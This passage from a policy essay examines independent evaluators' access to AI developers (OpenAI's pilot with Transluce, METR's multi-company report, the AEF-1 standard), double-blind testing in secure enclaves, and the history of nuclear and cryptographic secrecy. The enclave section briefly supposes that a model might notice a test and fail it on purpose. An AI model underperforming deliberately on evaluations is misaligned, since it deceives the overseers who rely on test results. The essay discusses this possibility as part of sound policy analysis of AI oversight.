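The same rule would let an Apollo evaluator join OpenAI at any time, but would then stop Apollo from assessing OpenAI for a year. Nobody would have to pay the evaluator to wait before changing jobs. But Apollo would lose the work because of a decision it could not prevent, and there are far fewer AI evaluators than accountants. A developer could even get rid of a troublesome evaluation organisation by hiring one of its staff. The rule would work better if the developer also had to give access to a replacement of equal standing and keep paying for the abandoned assessment.

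### Whether the access resembles an employee's

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Von Arx pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. She found it hard to imagine an employee who had no access to Slack and could discuss company business only with colleagues on an approved list.

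Her objection is that scoped access can keep evaluators from finding problems, as well as slowing them down. An employee who reads a complaint about a broken monitor can talk to the person who wrote it, open the code and look at the records in one afternoon. An evaluator may need permission for each step, and may never see the complaint. Scoped access works well for questions the evaluator thought of before arriving, but nobody outside the developer knew to ask about many of the worst problems.

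In OpenAI's defence, Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce has agreed in principle to a second assessment in early 2027 with broader access.

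Security is a fair reason to start cautiously. Slack also contains customers' business and employees' private conversations, which an evaluator doesn't need to read. Read-only access to the channels where safety and training staff work would answer most of Von Arx's objection with less risk to security and privacy. An ordinary OpenAI employee probably can't see everything either. But Altman chose to compare evaluators to employees, and he could have promised less.

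Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI admitted four credible groups without being forced to, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its White House commitments, which he finds plausible, and did not mention the promise. He hopes the company will treat the pilot as a step towards keeping the promise, which is still possible because most of the work has hardly begun.

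According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight by arguing that officials lack the necessary expertise and that outside groups such as Apollo can do the checking. Legislators who accept this argument need to know whether those groups have good enough access to do that checking.

### METR's terms for an assessment of several companies

Before the November agreements, METR had tried a different arrangement with several developers at once, which it described in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly its AI was improving.

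METR then wrote a private report for each company and a single public report, after the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. It planned to repeat the exercise periodically and did not tie it to the release of any model. This should reduce time pressure, since an evaluator asked for an opinion a week before a launch has little time to investigate, and the company has reason to want a short answer.

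METR's approval rule gave companies more control over their information than a redaction rule would have. Under METR's rule, non-public facts stayed secret unless the company agreed to release them, while under Transluce's agreement OpenAI has to ask for their removal. But METR got information about internal models from several competitors, who might not have taken part if they had risked losing control of it. A public report that covers internal models but omits some details may be more useful than a complete report on models already on sale.

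Voluntary exercises of this kind also need a rule for companies that withdraw. Some developers may join only if they can leave silently, because a public exit would look like an admission of poor results. But if five companies took part and the one with the worst private report withdrew unannounced, the public report would cover only the four safer companies, and readers would think the industry was safer than it was.

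Evaluators could avoid this by letting companies withdraw silently only until they receive their private reports. If a company withdrew after that, the evaluators would have to disclose the withdrawal in the public report, though they need not name the company. Readers might guess the name anyway, because there are so few leading developers. This may still be better than allowing silent withdrawal at any time, since a company that fears being identified can decide not to join at the start.

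### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

Some evaluators have tried to agree on terms they should all insist on. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering an evaluator's independence, its access and its openness about how it did the work. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI, but this does not by itself guarantee that the conditions are good.

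A shared minimum matters because evaluators compete for access. If Transluce refuses to let a developer veto its conclusions, the developer can look for another group that will accept the veto, and that group gets the access and publicity instead. If every respected evaluator refuses the same terms, the developer has to improve its offer or explain why it has no evaluator. This works only while most evaluators keep to the agreement, and a developer could still hire a consultancy that doesn't follow AEF-1. Developers may also come to treat the minimum as all they need to offer.

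Transluce has refused payment, which removes one obvious reason to please OpenAI. But its second assessment depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and the two sides have not settled the details. Transluce will be writing its first report while hoping for better access in 2027. It would have more freedom if OpenAI had signed both agreements at the start.

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contracting for OpenAI. This seems fair, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings and will use them to improve their models. The work could make the models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check. People who want AI development to slow down may also dislike it, since help with debugging a training run could make the run more productive.

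Companies pay their financial auditors too, and the system works tolerably well, but the law requires large companies to have an audit, and regulators can punish an auditor who does the job badly. AI evaluators mostly lack that legal support. Their main protection is their reputation, which they can keep only if they sometimes publish findings that a developer dislikes. METR did this in November 2026 with a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. According to NPR, the report made people in the field worry about how close developers are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

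### Testing without revealing the model or the test

Some disputes about access could be avoided if evaluators could test a model without seeing it or showing the developer the test. A *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer's hardware, can make this possible. It keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read the data.

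A double-blind evaluation in an enclave takes four steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will put the test questions to the model, mark the answers and release only an agreed result, such as a score.
2. The enclave's hardware issues a signed fingerprint of the program that it has loaded. Both sides check that this is the program they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the model's weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. Each side releases its decryption key only to the enclave that passed the check.
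4. The program runs the test and releases the result, and the enclave then deletes everything else.

Engineers also call the second step attestation, meaning that the hardware confirms which program is running. This is unrelated to OpenAI's attestations, in which the company confirms that its employees' statements are true.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried the method with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using a small public model in place of a secret one. The method stops anyone from stealing the weights through a careless evaluator, and it stops the developer from training its next model on the evaluator's questions. Keeping the questions secret is especially useful when they are themselves dangerous, as in a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

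The method suits fixed tests much better than investigations. Evaluators have to decide on their questions before they begin, and may learn only the score. Suppose a model gets 30% on a test of hacking skills. It may be bad at hacking, it may have refused to answer, or it may have noticed the test and failed on purpose. An evaluator would normally read the answers to find out. The two sides could agree to release the answers too, but each extra output reveals more about the model, and perhaps about the test if the developer can see that output.

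An enclave also can't show how a company behaves. A score from an encrypted test of the model would not have revealed the flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. The enclave doesn't prove that the developer supplied the right model either, since the developer could submit a better-behaved version and use another one internally. The hardware could record a fingerprint of the tested weights, but somebody would still have to compare it with the model on the developer's own servers.

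The hardware can fail as well. A leading model runs on many chips, so all of them and the connections between them need protection. In 2025, academic researchers used cheap equipment to extract secrets from enclaves made by leading chip companies. They needed physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the enclave is in its own data centre. The developer and the evaluator could use a neutral data centre, but the developer would then have to let its weights leave its own premises.

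## Secrecy in nuclear weapons and cryptography

In 1939, physicists argued about whether to publish research on nuclear fission. Unlike a developer and an evaluator who disagree about a publication, they had no contract to turn to, and their governments showed little interest. Within four years the US government had taken many of them into a secret project and was deciding what they could tell each other. It later sought similar control over cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, with much less success.

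### Szilard's campaign

The idea of keeping nuclear physics secret came mainly from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis. In 1933 he realised that if a particle could make a nucleus give off two more particles, each of those might do the same to another nucleus, creating a *chain reaction* of enormous power. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Britain's leading physicists thought the reaction was unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted to make money and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

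The danger became more realistic at the end of 1938, when scientists in Berlin discovered *fission*, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. A chain reaction would be possible only if each fission released enough new neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, doubted this would happen, and when Szilard asked him to keep the work secret, he replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for the worst.

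On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who was studying fission in Paris. Szilard said he might soon send a cable proposing that nobody publish on the subject. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. The cable did not come, so Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing, and estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. German troops had just invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, argued for holding back the Columbia results. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers.

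On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date but not print them. The recorded date would protect physicists' claims to have been first, which mattered a great deal to them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, as did a rival American group in Washington. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, agreed to it, although he doubted that the secret could be kept.

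Joliot refused. He believed in open science and expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. He also feared that he would lose the credit for his discoveries, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees without senior posts were behind the plan, and Weart thinks Joliot might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to him. An American news service had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already announced the main result.

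On 22 April *Nature* printed the French group's estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Szilard had won over almost everyone he approached, but the French group's refusal alone defeated the plan.

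### The review committee

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. Szilard asked a government committee to intervene, but an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* his paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the editor not to print it until the editor received a telegram releasing it (Szilard, 1940). He also persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis. Szilard knew that young physicists who had not yet made a name would lose most by not publishing, and he proposed a special fund to supplement their salaries. The government did not act on the idea.

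That May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper, but in June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not noticed the connection with fission, published the first step of the same process. A voluntary ban works only if people know which results are dangerous, and it is hard to tell them without spreading the dangerous idea.

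In the spring of 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a more reliable way to control publication by persuading the National Research Council, a scientific body, to set up a committee. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the US government's official account of the bomb project, describes how journal editors sent Breit uranium papers they were unsure about publishing. He circulated them among the six members of his subcommittee and told the editors whether to print them. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

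No law required this, but editors and scientists complied. France was collapsing under the German invasion, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The plan was also easier to carry out than Szilard's, since Breit needed the agreement of editors in only one country. Within a few years hardly any papers reached the committee, because most physicists had gone into war work. The withheld papers included two letters on the discovery of plutonium, whose details did not appear until after the war, according to Bernstein in *Secrets*.

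### What the silence did

Perhaps the most important result that American physicists withheld was a measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a *moderator*, such as graphite, to slow neutrons down so that they are more likely to split uranium. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons, and on average at least one must cause another fission to keep the reaction going. The reactor can therefore lose at most 60% of its neutrons, so a moderator that absorbs many of them is useless.

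In early 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon, the main constituent of graphite, absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but George Pegram, who administered the Columbia group, eventually took Szilard's side.

Later that year German scientists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Publication could well have saved the Germans from a serious mistake, but even with a working reactor they would have needed huge plants to make a bomb. The silence also misled friendly scientists. The French group, which escaped to Britain in 1940, had already chosen heavy water, and the British followed its lead.

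The absence of fission research from scientific journals alerted a Soviet physicist to secret American work. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, quotes the historian David Holloway's account of the physicist, Georgy Flerov. Flerov and a colleague had been candidates for a Stalin Prize for discovering that uranium sometimes splits by itself, but a referee objected that foreign scientists had shown no interest. Early in 1942, Flerov looked through American and British journals and found nothing on fission. The names of Fermi, Szilard, Teller and others had also disappeared. He concluded that the Americans had made the research secret, and wrote to Stalin that the country must build a uranium bomb without delay. That October, Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead a Soviet bomb project.

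Besides Flerov's letter, Stalin had warnings from Soviet spies who were reporting on the British research. But anyone who read the journals could have noticed the gap. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* was appearing once a month instead of twice because there was so little non-secret research to print.

### The Manhattan Project

In March 1942 President Roosevelt approved the programme that became the Manhattan Project, and asked for "absolute secrecy". According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, officials took this to mean hiding even the project's existence. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the project from that September.

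The Manhattan Project was too big to keep secret by employing only a few trustworthy people. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) found that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in mid-1944 and made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. It estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. Most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state, which produced uranium-235 and plutonium for the bombs. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most.

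Workers could quit, and many did. Monthly turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20%, and three resigned for every one the project dismissed. The project could tolerate these departures mainly because workers such as bricklayers had little secret information to reveal, often not knowing what the building they worked on was for.

Groves achieved this through strict compartmentalisation, giving people only the information their task required. When Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked his interviewer what the job was, the interviewer would say only that it was secret, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*. Barely 20 officials had formal access to information from every part of the project. All workers, including construction workers, had to sign a pledge of silence, the Nuclear Museum notes.

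Scientists at Los Alamos needed security clearances, which officials sometimes used to control people as well as to exclude them. In early 1942 the US Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed some radical petitions. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, overruled the Navy. Compton already knew about fission, so Bush thought it safer to have such people inside the project, sworn to secrecy and under observation. He suggested that the government might eventually need to bring in "practically every physicist in the country" with knowledge of the subject. Bush's argument is sensible when people already know the dangerous information, though many of today's AI developers would presumably prefer to rely on exclusion.

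### The exception at Los Alamos

Groves originally wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to be army officers in uniform. He gave way after objections from many of the people the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was trying to recruit. Oppenheimer also insisted that the scientists be able to talk to each other. In exchange, he accepted tight controls on contact with the outside world.

His rules of June 1943 gave scientists access to documents if this would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. Conversations had no formal limits. The laboratory held a weekly technical meeting, which Groves thought revealed too much about the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Designing a bomb involved problems in physics,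 chemistry, explosives and metallurgy that affected one another, so strictly dividing knowledge would probably have slowed the work badly.

The exception applied only within the Los Alamos laboratory. Groves forbade discussion of engineering details at Oak Ridge and of production schedules, though Los Alamos badly needed both. Compartmentalisation between the two sites was also dangerous. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that a visiting colleague had found workers at Oak Ridge storing uranium in a way that could have set off an accidental chain reaction. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount could be dangerous in water. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics to them, and engineers changed the plant.

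Censors at Los Alamos read all private mail from December 1943 onwards, and security officers monitored some long-distance calls. Until the autumn of 1944, residents could leave the area only in emergencies. After that they could make short trips, but not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and security men in nearby towns watched for anyone who broke the rules. Scientists needed approval from both Oppenheimer and the security office to visit another laboratory. Some of the best-known scientists travelled under false names.

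Many accepted this. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos*, Groves wrote that the scientists themselves had asked for censorship after rumours that someone was already opening their letters, and the physicist Darragh Nagle recalled that it did not bother him because the country was at war. Groves had an obvious reason to present censorship as the scientists' own request, but some of them may well have preferred open censorship to secret censorship. Life at Hanford was harder for some. Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor there, remembered drunkenness, depression and a feeling "almost like being in prison".

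### Leaks and spies

Information about the atomic bomb project leaked often, though mostly in small pieces. Citing the project's official history, Aftergood (2014) reports in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* that security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases in which project information had reached unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidents.

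In 1943, several clergymen in the South preached sermons about the devastating energy of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. When a Manhattan Project employee broke the rules, the usual penalty was a reprimand and a warning. The project's official history says that people kept the secret largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers.

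Some people also worked out the secret themselves. Seven Indian scientists visiting the United States in early 1945 asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee. Security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors insisted that any technical person could have deduced what was going on.

The worst failures of secrecy came from scientists inside the project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at the laboratory, separately supplied information that confirmed and added to Fuchs's. Neither knew that the other was a spy. Oppenheimer's openness may have given them more to report, but Fuchs worked on the design himself and would have known much of it under any rules. Security clearance caught neither man, and censorship could not stop a spy from passing information to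 his contact in person.

### Information that is born secret

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. The first version of the Atomic Energy Act would have allowed scientists to publish basic research freely and restricted only technical methods. During the hearings, news broke that Soviet spies had penetrated atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Congress dropped the distinction between basic research and technical methods, which it had also found hard to define.

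The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called *restricted data*, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Normally a document is secret only if an official decides it should be, but restricted data is secret until an official releases it. Lawyers therefore call it "born classified" or "born secret".

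By August 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission, which administered the act, had lifted restrictions on mathematics and most of the physical and biological sciences, but it still controlled research on fission, weapons and the heaviest elements. A new act in 1954 let private companies see some restricted data if they followed the commission's security rules.

The acts do not say whether an idea is born secret if a private citizen develops it without government money or information. The commission always believed it was. A lawyer at the Department of Justice doubted in 1965 that Congress had intended anything so drastic, and two years later the New York City Bar Association argued that treating such ideas as secret would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

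The question hardly mattered while almost everyone in the field worked for the government or its contractors. It became urgent around 1960, when private companies took an interest in gas centrifuges, which might produce uranium for bombs in small, easily hidden plants. The government still claims the power to classify private work on nuclear weapons, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that it last used this power in 2001.

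### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The US government asked a court to stop publication, arguing that Morland had combined scattered facts into a description that had never been public, and that this description was restricted data. It did not argue that he had stolen secrets or had access to classified documents. On 26 March Judge Robert Warren forbade the magazine to publish the article.

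Warren concluded that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He also took into account the skill Morland had needed to select and combine the relevant facts. This reasoning could apply to almost any good research, which often consists of seeing how known facts fit together. It is still somewhat persuasive, because a clear explanation can save a foreign weapons designer much more time than a collection of unsorted papers.

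That September, a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter with similar information, and the government abandoned the case. *The Progressive* then published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the government may forbid people to publish ideas they worked out for themselves, so the law remains uncertain. The magazine paid its own legal costs of about $250,000.

Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government itself leaked the secret by suing to suppress Morland's drawings. Before the lawsuit, few readers could have known whether the drawings were accurate.

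### The NSA and academic cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign governments' codes and protects America's own. In 2026 it reportedly asked two AI developers to pause their cryptography research. Until the 1970s the agency had little competition from universities. In 1976 Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie of Stanford University published the principles of *public-key cryptography*, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages over a line that others can overhear. British government cryptographers had already discovered these principles in secret.

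The NSA feared that foreign governments would use such methods to make their messages unreadable, or would learn how weak their existing codes were. It accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but regarded their technique as classified anyway, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed people on both sides. Hellman replied that businesses were starting to depend on computers and needed good codes. He had tried to stay out of the NSA's areas of work, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid.

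In July 1977 a man named Joseph Meyer wrote to the professional society that published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing research on codes might break arms export laws. Reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA, though a Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised Hellman that the university would defend him, but warned that he would have to serve any prison sentence himself.

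Hellman and two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present their work at a conference that October. The lawyer advised against letting the students speak. They were at greater risk than Hellman because the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. Hellman presented their papers while they stood on the stage with him, and nobody prosecuted him.

In April 1977, two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all work on cryptography. The foundation had already checked and found no such directive, but it agreed to let the NSA review grant applications. This review had limited value. The NSA did not object to an application from Ron Rivest of MIT because it was so general, and Rivest later used the money to help develop RSA, which became one of the most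 widely used public-key systems.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government did have legal power over inventors who wanted patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret.

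In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by one of its professors, George Davida. Six months later he received a secrecy order, which threatened him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he discussed the device's principles with anyone but federal agents. A group of inventors in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap device that scrambled voices on the radio. After public protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

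Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, blamed middle managers for the order on Davida, as they had not noticed that the material was already public. He had approved the Seattle order himself when his reviewers disagreed, because he thought the NSA should err on the side of national security. Inman said that no question would have arisen if Davida had published in a journal. Oddly, the law restricted people who told the government about an invention more than people who published it.

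The House Committee on Government Operations found that defence agencies had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders in 40 years. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors had a right to compensation, but had made only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, and the department settled few of them promptly.

Secrecy orders on patent applications could also outlast their purpose. The Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in 1970, partly because destroying the scrap securely would have cost about $650,000. The process would also have left secret material stuck to the furnace, making the furnace classified too. But the secrecy order on the tiles' patent application remained in force until 1975.

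### Voluntary review

Inman first wanted a law on cryptography modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but the idea had no chance. Congress wanted to free American business from military restrictions, and President Carter's administration was worried about academic freedom, so the NSA had to negotiate.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, together with the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA really needed. Mitchel Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the voluntary system that it recommended:

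1. The NSA tells researchers which subjects it wants to review.
2. Authors send their papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA promptly returns each paper and explains any changes or delay it wants, as far as secrecy allows.
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

Authors could decline to take part or ignore the result. Davida was the only group member to vote against the plan. He feared it would lead to compulsory controls, and thought it too hard to separate basic research from knowledge of real code systems.

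By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. Wallerstein points out that cryptography was unusually easy to review because it had only a few dozen researchers, who produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA knew the subject extremely well. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one containing a breakthrough, might appear in a journal before anyone could stop it. This could happen because authors sent their papers to the journal and the NSA at the same time.

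The National Science Foundation added a stricter review to some grants. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, who had helped Rivest develop RSA, learned that the foundation would not pay for part of his research because the NSA wanted to fund it. He feared the NSA would classify the results. The foundation eventually gave him the grant, but its terms required him to report anything that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's next grant and negotiated a milder one.

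The voluntary system lasted for about ten years. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it collapsed because the uses for cryptography grew so quickly. As banks, software companies and others began to need codes, the NSA could no longer reach most of the people working on them through a few journals and universities. A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged the system a failure. This seems harsh for its early years, though it stopped at most two papers, possibly because there were few to stop.

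The NSA had more lasting influence over technical standards. In the 1970s it tried to persuade IBM to shorten the keys of the Data Encryption Standard, a code that many banks and businesses used, from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so an exhaustive search was 256 times faster with 56-bit keys than with 64-bit ones. Weakening the standard didn't require anyone to keep quiet, and it affected customers who had never heard of Hellman's research.

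### Why nuclear secrecy was easier to enforce

The American government could control nuclear weapons much more easily than cryptography, because someone who knew how to build a bomb still needed uranium and enormous factories. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, and Wellerstein has seen estimates that it needed about 600,000 people to do so. The American government tried to control the supply of ore during the war and afterwards gave itself a monopoly on bomb materials. A cryptographer needed only a computer and some mathematics. In 1977, Rivest, Adleman and a colleague offered a description of RSA to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and they received 7,000 requests.

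During the war the government also employed or paid almost everyone in the United States who could do nuclear research. A physicist who disliked the rules had few other places to continue the work, and the younger men at Los Alamos depended on the government to defer their military service. By contrast, Hellman worked for a university and could publish without the NSA's permission. The growing computer industry gave cryptographers more employers and customers for their results.

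Researchers' consent also mattered. In 1940 most physicists feared a German bomb and could see why secrecy might help. In 1977 the NSA could not explain its fears without revealing which foreign codes it could read. Hellman found that the press usually sided with the researchers, so he gained from making the dispute public.

### What secrecy cost

The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress as well as from the enemy, because they feared that Congress might cut off the money or force a public debate. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to do both if the government refused to tell him what it was building. The secretary of war refused, and Engel eventually gave way. Secrecy from Germany and Japan had an obvious military justification, but it is harder to defend hiding a $2 billion programme from the people responsible for approving its funding. Telling several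 hundred members of Congress, however, would probably have exposed the secret.

In a memorandum of July 1944, Bohr argued for openness between countries because he expected secrecy to lead to an arms race. He met both Roosevelt and Churchill but persuaded neither. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have cooperated, but keeping the bomb secret did not prevent an arms race, and it left the public unable to discuss the risk until after the bombing of Hiroshima. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* argues that nuclear secrecy has done little to stop the spread of weapons but has continued to stifle debate about them.

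Secrecy could also hide individual dissent. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos before the end of the war, supposedly for reasons of conscience. According to *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), his full reasons were more complicated, and the story apparently did not become public until he wrote about it in 1985.

Restrictions on cryptography interfered with ordinary scientific work. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes conflicts over review clauses in research contracts, limits on contact with foreign visitors, and export rules that applied even to scientific meetings inside the United States. The rules were vague, so researchers could break them without knowing it.

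Hellman and Inman both later had doubts about their part in the dispute. Hellman still thought he had been right to publish most of his work, but admitted that the wish to make an impact had influenced him more than the arguments. Inman found that foreign governments adopted the new codes much more slowly than he had feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that, looking back, he wished strong codes had reached American companies sooner, and cited the theft of F-35 fighter designs as an example of the damage that poor commercial security can do.

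## Government secrecy applied to AI research

In the 1980s, the NSA asked academics to show it their cryptography papers. In late 2026 it reportedly went further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. It may have had little choice but to ask, because American law gives the government few ways to make a private company keep its own research secret, and most of them are much older than modern AI.

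### What the US government can restrict

| Power | What it restricts | Reach into privately funded AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it | None, unless the company does secret work for the government or the information concerns nuclear weapons |
| Patent secrecy orders | Inventions in patent applications | Only if the developer applies for a patent |
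| Export rules | Sending certain technology abroad, or sharing it with foreign nationals at home | Mainly unpublished technology on the government's control list |
| Security clearances | What people who have seen secrets may later say | Only people who accepted the terms |
| Travel limits | Leaving the country | Almost none |

Officials can't classify a training method that a developer pays for itself, however dangerous it may be, because it is not government information. They can classify what a developer produces under a government contract, but not the rest of its research. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded such contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each.

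Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the government claims that information about them is secret no matter who discovers it. If a private company's model worked out a bomb design, the design could be restricted data. Anthropic has let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, test its models for such knowledge. A company without access to nuclear secrets could hardly judge the models' answers itself.

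A developer can avoid a patent secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Many developers already keep their training methods as trade secrets, because a patent would make them public. The Federation of American Scientists counted about 6,000 secrecy orders in force in 2022, but outsiders can't tell how many concern AI.

Export rules apply more widely within private companies. If a company tells a foreign national about controlled technology, the Commerce Department treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a *deemed export*, even if it happens inside the United States. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, so two Chinese engineers at the same company may have different rights to see the same file. The company needs a licence only if the technology requires one for that country. Technology for making advanced chips often requires one, but most methods for training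 language models have not.

Governments have occasionally applied export controls to AI itself. In 2020 the United States began requiring licences to export a narrow kind of software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. The same year, China added personalised recommendation technology to its export control list, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration adopted a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.

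A US rule from October 2022 comes closest to restricting people's careers. It requires US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before they help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some Americans left jobs at Chinese chip companies as a result. The rule applies even to people who reveal no secrets, so it also restricts the use of tacit knowledge.

People with a security clearance must promise never to reveal secrets. Many must also submit their later writing to officials before publication, a process called *prepublication review*. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced this requirement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission. The government did not claim that the book revealed any secrets, but he still had to give up his earnings from it. An AI researcher who once held a clearance could face similar limits long after moving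 to a private company.

The United States does not require private researchers to get permission to go abroad. The government can revoke a passport on national security grounds, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1981 in the case of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's agents. Revoking the passport of an engineer who had only accepted a job in Beijing would be much harder to justify.

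### Fundamental research and free speech

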